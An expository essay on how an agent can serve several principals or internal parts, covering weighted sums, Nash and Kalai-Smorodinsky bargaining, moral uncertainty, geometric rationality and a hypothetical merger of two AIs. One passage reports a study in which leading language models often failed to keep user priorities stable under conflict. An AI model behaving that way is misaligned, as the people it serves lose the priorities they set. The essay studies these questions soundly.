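# Bargaining among an agent's parts and principals, and whether one comes to dominate

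## Principals, parts and the problem of serving them together

An agent is anything that chooses actions by following a rule, such as a person, a company, a robot or a piece of software. Often it has to choose on behalf of more than one set of interests. A jointly owned machine has owners who want different things, and some economists and psychologists describe a single person as a collection of parts with wants of their own. In both cases, the agent has to turn several rankings of the options into one course of action. Bargaining theory, social choice theory and decision theory offer different solutions, which vary in how well the compromise survives once the agent begins to learn about the world.

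### A shared robot and a divided person

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how a domestic robot should act when Alice and Bob, the couple who bought it, give it conflicting commands. Each is a principal, meaning a person, firm or state on whose behalf an agent acts. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for software agents with different owners, adds that the agent is accountable to its principal. Alice and Bob exist apart from the robot, and if they cannot agree on how it should behave, each can buy their own robot.

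Giving each user a separate agent can be a poor fallback. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, in four simulated settings with a scarce shared resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of agents that could message each other achieved 30%. In a simulated clinic, however, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Sharing one agent works better when separate agents coordinate badly, as they often do at present.

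*Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) models a divided person as three players, using the example of Robinson Crusoe choosing between napping and weaving fishing nets. "Hot" is impulsive and leans towards napping, "Cold" leans towards weaving, and "Ego" has no taste for either activity. Ego divides the available time between Hot and Cold to maximize γ × (Cold's utility) + (1 − γ) × (Hot's utility), where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, Hot spends its whole share napping and Cold spends its whole share weaving, although each would do some of both if it controlled the entire day.

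Hot and Cold are parts, or subagents, which are components of one agent that a theorist models as having their own preferences. The theorist cannot ask them what they prefer, and the same behaviour may have a simpler description. *Some Work and Some Play* models the choice between labour and leisure with one utility for the reward and another for the leisure, without separate selves. Liu and colleagues point out that their own model reduces to the standard theory of a single self if Ego cares directly about naps and nets and can choose them itself.

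Having varied wants is not enough to justify describing a person as made up of parts. The economist Thomas Schelling, in one of the Tanner Lectures, describes someone who is a warrior by day and a romantic by night, and remarks that "the different persons are not in a quarrel with each other". But in *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management* (1978), he notes that some smokers carry no cigarettes and so go to the greater trouble of begging for them. A person with one settled ranking of the options would have no reason to make a favourite option harder to get. Here it helps to speak of two parts, each able to get control some of the time, though this does not establish that the brain contains two little agents.

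The word "party" covers both principals and parts wherever an argument applies equally to them.

### What a utility function measures

In expected utility theory, each party has a number, called a utility, for every outcome, and the value of a gamble is the average of those utilities weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The utilities come from the party's choices between gambles. Suppose Alice likes a clean kitchen best, with utility 1, and no housework being done least, with utility 0. If she is indifferent between a clean bathroom for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of a clean kitchen and a 70% chance of no housework, the clean bathroom has utility 0.3.

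Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the four axioms behind this construction. Completeness means that the party can rank any two gambles. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs everything else. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two gambles in equal proportions does not change which one the party prefers.

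The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. If U represents Alice's preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. Her choices therefore leave open both the zero point and the scale of her utility function. For Alice alone this is harmless. It becomes a problem when someone wants to add her utility to Bob's, because nothing in either person's choices reveals how many of his units equal one of hers. The sum needs a rate of exchange. It does not need a common zero point, since moving Bob's zero adds the same constant to every option and leaves their order alone. (The Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains, needs a zero point for each party but no rate of exchange.)

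### Policies and Pareto-optimality

A policy specifies what the agent will do after each thing it might observe. Suppose the robot has time for one job a day. A clean kitchen is worth 6 to Alice and nothing to Bob. Work in the garden is worth nothing to Alice, but to Bob it is worth 10 on a dry day and 2 on a wet one. Both think dry and wet mornings are equally likely. The table gives each policy's expected utilities ex ante, meaning by each party's own beliefs before the robot has observed anything.

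| Policy | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen always | 6 | 0 |
| Garden always | 0 | 6 |
| Garden if dry, kitchen if wet | 3 | 5 |
| Kitchen if dry, garden if wet | 3 | 1 |

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for some party and worse for none. The policy in the last row fails this test, since the one above it gives Bob more and Alice no less. The other three are Pareto-optimal, including "kitchen always", which ignores Bob completely, because Pareto-optimality does not require fairness. Critch similarly observes that if two nations share an AI system, serving one without regard for the other is Pareto-optimal, but no one would expect the neglected nation to agree to it.

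It is, however, closely connected to weighted sums. If Alice's expected utility has weight w and Bob's has weight 1 − w, the largest sum comes from "garden always" when w is below 1/4, from the weather-dependent plan in the third row when w is between 1/4 and 5/8, and from "kitchen always" when w is above 5/8. The wasteful plan in the fourth row does not give the largest sum for any value of w.

More generally, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two expected utilities for some choice of weights. Critch lets the agent draw a random number at the start and use it to choose which policy to commit to. If we plot every pair of expected utilities the agent can reach, these random mixtures fill in the straight line between any two points, so the set is convex. We can therefore draw a straight line through any Pareto-optimal point with the entire set on one side, and the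 slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had reached weighted sums by another route, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns a collective ranking of gambles, which could be a social planner's or a shared robot's. It has three conditions, with everyone using the same probabilities:

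- each party's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility;
- the collective ranking satisfies them too;
- if one gamble is at least as good as another for every party, it is at least as good collectively, and if it is also better for some party, it is collectively better (the ex ante Pareto principle).

The collective ranking therefore orders gambles by the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, where the weights are fixed positive numbers. Harsanyi's original version made only the weaker assumption that gambles equally good for everyone are equally good collectively, which allows some weights to be zero or negative.

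Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs hardly any mathematics, and it carries over to the robot. Suppose for the moment that the robot could do both jobs, and compare two ways of using a fair coin. In the joint toss, heads brings Alice a clean kitchen and Bob a tended garden, and tails brings neither of them anything. In the split toss, heads brings Alice her kitchen and Bob nothing, while tails brings Bob his garden and Alice nothing. Alice has a 50% chance of a clean kitchen under both arrangements and Bob has a 50% chance of a tended garden, so both are indifferent, and by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good collectively. Write V for collective utility and set V(neither) = 0. Since V is also an expected utility,

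½ V(both) = ½ V(Alice only) + ½ V(Bob only).

After the factors of one half cancel, the value of satisfying both Alice and Bob is the sum of the values of satisfying each alone. When Bob is unaffected, the collective ranking has to follow Alice's, so V(Alice only) is her utility multiplied by a fixed number, which is her weight.

Someone who cares about equal outcomes may prefer the joint toss, because it never leaves one person with something and the other with nothing. That preference violates the Pareto principle. Some critics of the proof therefore reject the principle for gambles but keep it for outcomes that are certain, while others reject the independence axiom for the collective ranking. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto principle still produce a ranking close to a weighted sum.

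Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, extend the theorem to a shared agent that makes a sequence of decisions. If the principals hold the same beliefs, the agent can keep the same weights throughout and make each decision separately. With equal weights, the robot on a dry morning compares half of 10 with half of 6 and goes to the garden. On a wet morning it compares half of 2 with half of 6 and cleans the kitchen. It thus follows the third policy in the table without having to look it up. When the principals' beliefs differ, fixed weights are no longer guaranteed to work.

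A fixed weighted sum of utilities is itself a utility function. So if a person's parts have the same beliefs and their utilities are combined this way, the person behaves exactly like someone with no parts, which is awkward for anyone who believes in parts.

### Which weights?

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and preferences alone cannot determine them. If we record Bob's utilities in units ten times as large, his 5 becomes 0.5. His preferences are the same, but an unweighted sum now favours "kitchen always" (6 against 3.5 for the weather-dependent plan).

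One remedy is to set the scales by a rule. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add axioms, among them anonymity (it must not matter who holds which preferences), that force each person's utility to run from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best. The planner then adds the results. One version measures best and worst among the alternatives actually available, the other among everything conceivable in the setting, so under the second an unavailable option can change which policy wins. Under the first version, both parties' scales for the four policies in the table run from 0 to 6, and the weather-dependent plan wins. Suppose the couple can imagine, but do not own, a greenhouse attachment worth 12 to Bob and nothing to Alice. Under the second version, Bob's scale then runs from 0 to 12, so each of his units counts half as much as each of Alice's,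 and "kitchen always" wins.

Another remedy is to have someone outside set the priorities. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents the problem of serving several users as a weighted sum, with weights set from outside and hard limits on who may overrule whom and who may see what. This suits a firm with a chain of command, provided that the assistant keeps to the priorities. Of the 26 language models tested, the leading ones often failed to keep priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. Alice and Bob can't use this remedy because they have no superior to set the weights, so they must bargain.

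### Bayes' rule in odds form

Whatever the weights, the agent will learn as it goes. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change belief, and its simplest form uses odds, the ratio of two probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under hypothesis 1 ÷ its probability under hypothesis 2).

Suppose one forecast gives an 80% chance of rain on each day of the week and another gives 40%, with the days independent under both. Someone who finds them equally credible starts at odds of 1:1. Rain on Monday multiplies the odds in favor of the wetter forecast by 80/40, giving 2:1, and rain on Tuesday makes them 4:1, a probability of 80%. A dry Wednesday multiplies them by 20/60, giving 4:3. Each day's evidence affects the odds only through the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasts gave to what happened. These ratios multiply, so a forecast that predicts slightly but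 steadily better ends up heavily favored. If something happens that a forecast gave no chance, the probability of that forecast falls to zero and stays there.

### How a compromise can come apart

Alice may want to reopen the deal once she learns the weather. Before she knew it, the weather-dependent plan was worth 3 to her, but on a dry morning she knows that the robot is going to the garden and that she gets nothing that day. Any change would now be at Bob's expense, so he has no reason to agree, and the compromise depends on whether something holds Alice to it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their own proposal can work only if the principals still uphold the contract once they know who has gained from it. The parts of a person have no such contract, and in Schelling's account the wayward part needs control only occasionally to wreck the other's plan.

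A compromise can also fail while everyone keeps to it, because its own rule changes how much weight each party's wishes get. Liu and colleagues cite a study of food purchases in which the healthy share declines from January to December each year. The study models the shopper as a healthy and an unhealthy self whose weights change over time, but not by any particular rule. In Critch's analysis of principals with differing beliefs, the weights follow a rule very like Bayes' rule, so the party whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes gains weight and the other loses it. If this goes far enough, one party's weight gets so close to 1 that the other's wishes no longer affect what the agent does, even though both accepted the terms at the start.

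## How Nash bargaining picks a compromise

Alice and Bob have no superior to set an exchange rate between their utilities, but each knows how they would fare without an agreement. The mathematician John Nash showed that this knowledge, together with four conditions that a settlement should meet, singles out one compromise.

### Nash's problem and his four axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represents a negotiation between two parties by a set S and a disagreement point d. S contains every pair of utilities that the parties can reach by agreement, and it is convex because they can agree to random mixtures of plans. The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), is the pair of utilities they get if they don't reach an agreement. Nash assumes that both parties are rational, know each other's preferences, are equally skilled at bargaining and could both gain from some agreement. A solution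 is a rule F that assigns to every S and d the pair of utilities F(S, d) that the parties settle on.

Nash requires four things of the rule. In the modern form that Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them, they are roughly these:

- Pareto-optimality: F(S, d) is a Pareto-optimal point of S.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parties leaves S and d unchanged, then F₁(S, d) = F₂(S, d).
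- Scale invariance: replacing each utility uᵢ by aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ positive, changes the numbers in F(S, d) in the same way, so the actual agreement stays the same.
- Contraction independence: if T is a smaller set inside S, and F(S, d) lies in T, then F(T, d) = F(S, d).

Contraction independence means that removing options that were not chosen does not change the compromise. Many authors call it "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It differs from the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

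Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Among the points that leave neither party below the disagreement point, it selects the one with the largest Nash product:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

Nash illustrates his solution with a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but Nash warns that the units are arbitrary, so these figures do not mean that Bill did better.

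### The robot again

Suppose the robot stays in its box until Alice and Bob agree, so that d = (0, 0). The products are then 0 for "kitchen always" (6 for Alice, 0 for Bob), 0 for "garden always" (0 for Alice, 6 for Bob) and 15 for the weather-dependent plan (3 for Alice, 5 for Bob).

The Nash solution is the weather-dependent plan, even if the couple can choose between plans at random. If they adopt that plan with probability t and "kitchen always" otherwise, Alice expects 6 − 3t and Bob expects 5t. The product, 30t − 15t², rises until t reaches 1. Mixing in "garden always" also lowers the product.

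If we record Bob's utilities in units ten times as large, every product shrinks by the same factor, so the weather-dependent plan still has the largest product. The same change made an unweighted sum switch to "kitchen always".

Changing the disagreement point can change the outcome. If Alice can get 2 from a small kitchen robot of her own, d becomes (2, 0) and the product becomes (4 − 3t) × 5t. This is largest at t = 2/3, where Alice gets 4 and Bob gets about 3.3. Owning the small robot raises Alice's payoff by 1, even though she never uses it.

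### Why the axioms force the product

We can illustrate the proof with the same figures. We set d back to (0, 0) and divide Alice's utilities by 3 and Bob's by 5, which scale invariance permits. The weather-dependent plan moves to (1, 1), "kitchen always" to (2, 0) and "garden always" to (0, 1.2). The coordinates of every point in the rescaled set add up to at most 2.

The same holds in every problem once we rescale the point with the largest product to (1, 1). Suppose the two gains at some achievable point added up to more than 2. A short step from (1, 1) towards that point would increase the sum. Close to (1, 1), a small change in the product is almost equal to the change in the sum, so the step would also raise the product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product available.

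The whole set therefore lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. We can enclose it in a large square that has one side on that line and is symmetric between the parties. If Alice and Bob could reach every point in the square, Pareto-optimality and symmetry would lead them to (1, 1). Their actual set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence they settle there too. Undoing the rescaling converts this solution back to the original units.

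### Unequal bargaining power and more parties

Symmetry is reasonable when the parties have an equal claim on the agent. If we drop it and keep the other axioms, we get the weighted Nash product, which also works for any number of parties:

(x₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (xₙ − dₙ)^pₙ.

Each exponent pᵢ is party i's bargaining power, and the exponents add up to 1. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten proposed this version in 1972, according to Anbarci and Sun.

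Bargaining power affects the outcome differently from a weight in a sum. With a weight of 0.9 for Alice, the robot always cleans the kitchen and Bob gets nothing. With a bargaining power of 0.9, Alice gets 5.4 and Bob still gets 1. An outcome that gave Bob no gain would have a product of zero, so he keeps some gain over his disagreement point as long as his power is above zero, and the same holds for Alice. The weather-dependent plan remains the solution whenever Alice's power is between 1/6 and 1/2.

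### Weights that come out of the solution

There is nevertheless a weighted sum behind every Nash solution. Write gᵢ for party i's gain at the solution. The point that maximizes the product also maximizes its logarithm,

p₁ log g₁ + p₂ log g₂ + … + pₙ log gₙ.

If party i's utility changes by a small amount δᵢ, the logarithm changes by about (pᵢ/gᵢ)δᵢ. At the maximum, no achievable small step can make the total of these changes positive. Because S is convex, the straight path from the solution to any other point stays inside S, so a small step towards that point is always possible. It follows that no point in S has a higher value of

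(p₁/g₁)u₁ + (p₂/g₂)u₂ + … + (pₙ/gₙ)uₙ

than the solution itself. Each party's weight is therefore its bargaining power divided by its gain, up to a common factor. With equal power and gains of 3 and 5, the weights are in the ratio 5:3, so Alice's is 5/8. If we measure Bob's utility in the larger units, his gain falls to 0.5 and his weight rises tenfold relative to hers, which cancels the change.

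The couple did not have to agree on a rate of exchange beforehand, because the bargain determines the weights. But the weights alone may not identify the bargain. With Alice's weight at 5/8, "kitchen always" ties with the weather-dependent plan, and only the product distinguishes them. And if Bob could hire a gardener worth 2 to him, the solution would stay the same while Alice's weight fell to 1/2.

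Fixing the scales first, as Peitler and Schlag do, can have worse results. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of compromise between distant agents who cannot communicate, tests a rule that gives every party's utilities the same variance and then adds them. In one two-party example, the rule selects an outcome worth −1 to one party and 3 to the other, although both would get 0 by acting on their own, so the first party has no reason to take part. Nash bargaining excludes outcomes that leave any party worse off than acting alone.

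### Where the largest sum meets the largest minimum

A utilitarian maximizes the sum of utilities, and the simplest kind of egalitarian maximizes the lowest one. Both need a common scale, and each rule has its own "utility monster", a party that gets almost everything because of its numbers. For the utilitarian this is a party with huge numbers, and for the egalitarian it is one whose numbers can barely rise. If Bob's utilities are multiplied by 100, the utilitarian now chooses "garden always", since Bob's 600 far exceeds anything Alice could get. The egalitarian now has the robot follow "kitchen always" about 99% of the time, because a tiny amount of gardening already brings Bob level with Alice.

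The utilitarian and egalitarian rules agree at one scaling, where each party's gain at the Nash solution is exactly 1. The average gain, weighted by bargaining power, is then also 1. If some other plan had an average of 1 + ε, mixing a small chance of it into the Nash solution would raise the average gain at a rate of ε. The average logarithm of the gains would rise at the same rate, because the gains are all close to 1. But the Nash solution already maximizes that average logarithm, so no plan can have an average gain above 1. No plan can give every party a gain above 1 either, since the average would then exceed 1 too.

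Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining* traces the link between the three solutions to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1969. A utilitarian who already has a rate of exchange will not find this link persuasive, since the scaling depends on knowing the Nash solution first. For someone without a rate of exchange, the link shows that the same settlement can satisfy both ideals.

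### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

Of the four axioms, contraction independence has drawn the most criticism. If Bob loses his best possible outcome, perhaps he should expect less, even if nobody would have chosen it. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) keep the other three axioms but replace this one with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other parties' best possible outcomes stay the same.

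Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Alice and Bob could each hope for a gain of 6. A 75% chance of the weather-dependent plan and a 25% chance of "kitchen always" gives each of them 3.75, or 62.5% of that maximum. Nash's rule gives Alice 50% of her maximum and Bob 83% of his.

Removing "garden always" from the list leaves the Nash solution unchanged. But it lowers Bob's best outcome from 6 to 5, which shifts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 4 for Alice and about 3.3 for Bob, even though the old agreement is still available.

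Nash's rule can also give an awkward result, in which an improvement to the robot leaves Alice worse off. Suppose the robot's plans are worth (6, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 6), and an engineer adds one worth (3, 6). The Nash solution moves from (4, 4) to (3, 6), so Alice gets 3 instead of 4, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at (4, 4).

Under both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, a party gets a worse deal if it dislikes risk, so it has a motive to hide its caution. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If both are neutral towards risk, each rule gives a tariff of 0.5. If the country dislikes risk, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, Nash's rule gives 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives 0.38.

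The choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions depends on whether the best outcome each party could have hoped for should affect the compromise. If it should, a theorist who treats the parts of one agent as the parties has to choose the list of options with special care, because adding an extreme option that the agent would never take could shift the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

### What happens if there is no bargain?

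For two people, the disagreement point is partly a matter of fact, such as whether Alice owns another robot. Two parts of one mind cannot walk away from each other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, confront this difficulty in the case of a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat each theory as a party, with a bargaining power equal to the person's credence in it, meaning the probability the person gives it. Since nothing would literally happen if the theories failed to agree, they consider several stipulations:

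- each theory gets its worst outcome, either among all the options or among the Pareto-optimal ones;
- a lottery selects one theory to decide everything, with chances equal to the credences;
- the person does nothing, or does whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The choice of disagreement point d affects the result. In the robot example, using the worst outcomes gives d = (0, 0), and the solution is the weather-dependent plan. Using a fair lottery over who controls the robot gives d = (3, 3), and the solution moves to 3.6 for Alice and 4 for Bob. The lottery treats them alike, but it guarantees Alice 3, which is all she gets under the weather-dependent plan.

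With only two options, the lottery leaves nothing to bargain over. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves gives the example of someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. The solution is to eat meat with 90% probability, however serious the wrong would be. Greaves also notes that the method gives almost no guidance once the person has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. The gain under that theory is always zero, so the product is zero for every option.

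A badly placed disagreement point can make the Nash solution the option preferred on a theory with very little credence. Suppose a person has 99% credence in a theory that gives option A a value of 1 and option B a value of 0, and 1% credence in a second theory that reverses these values. If disagreement has a value of −1,000 on the first theory and 0 on the second, the Nash solution is B. On the first theory, any agreement is at least 1,000 better than disagreement, so the loss of 1 from choosing B over A hardly changes that theory's factor in the product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this and leave open whether real cases meet it.

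*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a case with a more natural fallback. Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating any. If she spends half her savings as each theory recommends, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. This split is the disagreement point. Both theories rank spending the money on bed nets against malaria above it, so both can gain from bargaining.

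### Who counts as a party?

The formula also requires a list of parties, and there may be more than one reasonable way to list an agent's parts. Suppose Alice enters the negotiation twice, as "Alice the cook" and "Alice the diner", with identical utilities. If the two Alices divide her bargaining power between them, nothing changes, because xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ. If each has as much power as Bob, the product contains Alice's gain squared. Her utility then rises from 3 to 4, and Bob's falls from 5 to about 3.3.

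Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) proves that the weighted solutions are exactly those that arise from equal bargaining when one or both sides have several copies. A side with bargaining power of 2/3 therefore does as well as it would if two copies of it bargained equally with one copy of the other side.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution resists copying of the kind Kalai defined, but *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) shows that this protection fails if a party can divide its utility among its copies as it likes. The solution can also be unfair to real people who share a goal. Treutlein considers three people sharing a surplus of one unit, two of whom have the same utility function, so whatever benefits one benefits the other. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half of the surplus to their shared cause, while Nash's gives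 it two thirds. Treutlein prefers Nash's division because the cause has two supporters.

Parties can lose as much by merging as they would gain by splitting. If three people with equal power divide a cake, and each person's utility is proportional to their slice, each gets a third. If two of them merge into a single party with the same power as the third person, that party gets half and each of its members gets a quarter. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find more generally that forming a coalition does not benefit its members in pure bargaining, although it can in other situations.

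Giving each principal equal bargaining power is defensible because principals are distinct however the theorist describes them. The number of parts in an agent, however, depends on how finely the theorist divides its motives. The theorist should therefore fix each motive's total power before dividing it, or the compromise will depend on how the theorist chose to describe the mind.

### One decision or two?

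The solution can also depend on how choices are divided into separate decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory, which value the four combinations as follows.

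| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, Nash's rule requires a fair coin toss for each choice. The expected value is then 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one problem, the solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which has a value of 9 under both theories. This solution follows each theory on the choice where that theory assigns higher stakes.

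Weighted sums with fixed weights avoid this problem whenever each theory adds up the values of the separate choices. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to one such method, partly for this reason. In the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they considered the question open.

Suppose the robot applies Nash's rule afresh each morning, after looking at the weather, with d = (0, 0). On a dry day the choice is between 6 for Alice and 10 for Bob, and a fair coin gives them 3 and 5 on average. On a wet day Bob can get at most 2, so the coin gives them 3 and 1 on average. If dry and wet days are equally common, their long-run averages are 3 and 3. Bargaining once over the whole policy would have given them 3 and 5, so bargaining every morning leaves Bob 2 worse off on average and Alice no better off.

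## Geometric averaging of one agent's competing motives

Alice and Bob did better by bargaining once over a whole policy than by bargaining every morning. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of online posts, applies the same idea to a single agent with competing motives. The agent treats each motive as a part with its own utility function and picks the policy with the highest geometric mean of the parts' expected utilities.

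### Which average goes where

The arithmetic mean of 2 and 8 is 5, while their geometric mean is 4, the square root of 2 × 8. Like the Nash product, a geometric mean is zero if any of the numbers being averaged is zero.

Give each part i a utility function Uᵢ with values between 0 and 1, and a bargaining power pᵢ, with the powers adding up to 1. The agent scores a lottery L by

G(L) = (E[U₁])^p₁ × (E[U₂])^p₂ × … × (E[Uₙ])^pₙ,

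where E[Uᵢ] is part i's expected utility from L. Garrabrant calls a preference ordering geometrically rational if some set of parts and powers produces scores that put all lotteries in that order. With only one part, this is ordinary expected utility theory. With several, it is the weighted Nash product with every disagreement point set at 0.

The agent first takes the arithmetic average over outcomes for each part, then takes the geometric average across the parts. Suppose two parts have equal power, and a fair coin decides which gets 1 and which gets 0. Each part expects ½, so the coin flip scores √(½ × ½) = ½. If the agent averaged across the parts first, each outcome would score √(1 × 0) = 0, and so would the coin flip.

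### Work and play in five worlds

Garrabrant's main example is a person torn between saving the world and playing video games. The work part has 2/3 of the power and the play part has 1/3. The person is equally likely to be in any of five worlds, and learns which before deciding how to spend their time. Working full time is worth 1 to the work part in world 1, 2 in world 2, and so on up to 5 in world 5. Playing full time is worth 1 to the play part in every world.

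Since the work part has twice the power, the plan with the highest geometric mean is the one that maximizes work² × play. The table adds up each part's utility over the five worlds. Dividing by five to get expected utilities would not change the ranking.

| Plan | Work | Play | Work² × play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in every world | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Work in worlds 2 to 5 | 14 | 1 | 196 |
| Work in worlds 3 to 5 | 12 | 2 | 288 |
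| Work in worlds 4 and 5 | 9 | 3 | 243 |
| Work two thirds of the time in every world | 10 | 1.67 | 167 |

The best plan is to work in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and play in worlds 1 and 2. Both parts prefer it to a fixed two-thirds split because it moves the work to the worlds where work does the most good. Dividing the time within one world does not improve on this plan. Working only half the time in world 3 lowers the product to about 276, and working half the time in world 2 as well as full time in worlds 3 to 5 lowers it to about 254.

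Dividing each motive's power by its gain gives the implied weights, (2/3)/12 = 1/18 for work and (1/3)/2 = 3/18 for play, so one unit of play counts as much as three units of work. With these weights, work has the higher weighted value in worlds 4 and 5, play has the higher value in worlds 1 and 2, and the two tie in world 3.

An agent that maximized the weighted sum with these weights would accept any division of its time in world 3. The product, by contrast, is highest when the person works all the time there. If the person works for a fraction x of the time, the product equals 9(3 + x)²(3 − x), which rises until it levels off at x = 1. If the work part's power were 0.6 instead of 2/3, the person would work only 60% of the time in world 3.

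Under the best plan, someone who turns out to be in world 5 never plays. The plan makes up for this by giving the play part games in worlds 1 and 2, but Garrabrant doubts that a wish to play works like this, since people mostly want to play in the world they are actually in. In a revised version, five play parts, one for each world, replace the single one. Each has a power of 1/15 and cares only about its own world, while the work part still cares about every world equally. The person now works none of the time in world 1, half the time in world 2, and 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5.

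The work part's total falls from 12 to 10, and total play rises from 2 to about 2.3. Although play has the same combined power as before, the plan changes because games in one world no longer make up for a lack of them in another.

These proportions are moderate only because the worlds are fairly similar. If full-time work is worth 1 in four of the worlds and 100 in the fifth, under the revised version, the person works 91% of the time in the fifth world and not at all in the others.

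### Why the agent may prefer a lottery

Suppose option A is worth 1 to one part and 0 to another, option B is worth the reverse, and the parts have equal power. Each option scores 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores ½, so the agent strictly prefers the toss to either option.

No expected-utility maximizer can have this preference. As *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) explains, expected utility is linear in the probabilities that a policy gives to the options, so one of the unmixed options is always at least as good as any mixture. A geometric mean is not linear in those probabilities. If the agent chooses A with probability q, the score is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0 when q is 0 or 1 and highest when q is 1/2.

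With unequal powers, the best q is the power of the part that favours A, so a part with a power of 2/3 gets its way two thirds of the time. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 reconstruction of Garrabrant's argument, uses this fact to derive Thompson sampling, a known method. For example, an agent may have to choose repeatedly among several slot machines with unknown payouts. For each machine, one part of the agent wants only that machine to be chosen, and its power equals the current probability that the machine is the best one. The agent therefore plays each machine with that probability. It keeps trying the less promising machines until the evidence rules them out, whereas an agent that maximized only the expected payout of its next play would stick to the current favourite.

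The result depends on the level at which geometric averaging begins. Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* points out that uncertainty inside a hypothesis creates a voting bloc. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, with equal stakes, and the first recommends going left while the others recommend going right. If each hypothesis is a separate part, the agent goes left 40% of the time. If the first two form one part that maximizes expected utility internally, that part always favors going left, and the agent goes left 75% of the time.

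### Two AIs that want to merge

The merger of two agents provides another argument for randomizing. In a mailing list post, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs could avoid repeated bargaining by building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utilities and giving it everything they own. They would only need to check the new AI once, while building it.

Less than two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described a case in which this fails. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other wants at least 60% to become staples. They cannot both succeed, and splitting the universe equally gives each a utility of 0.

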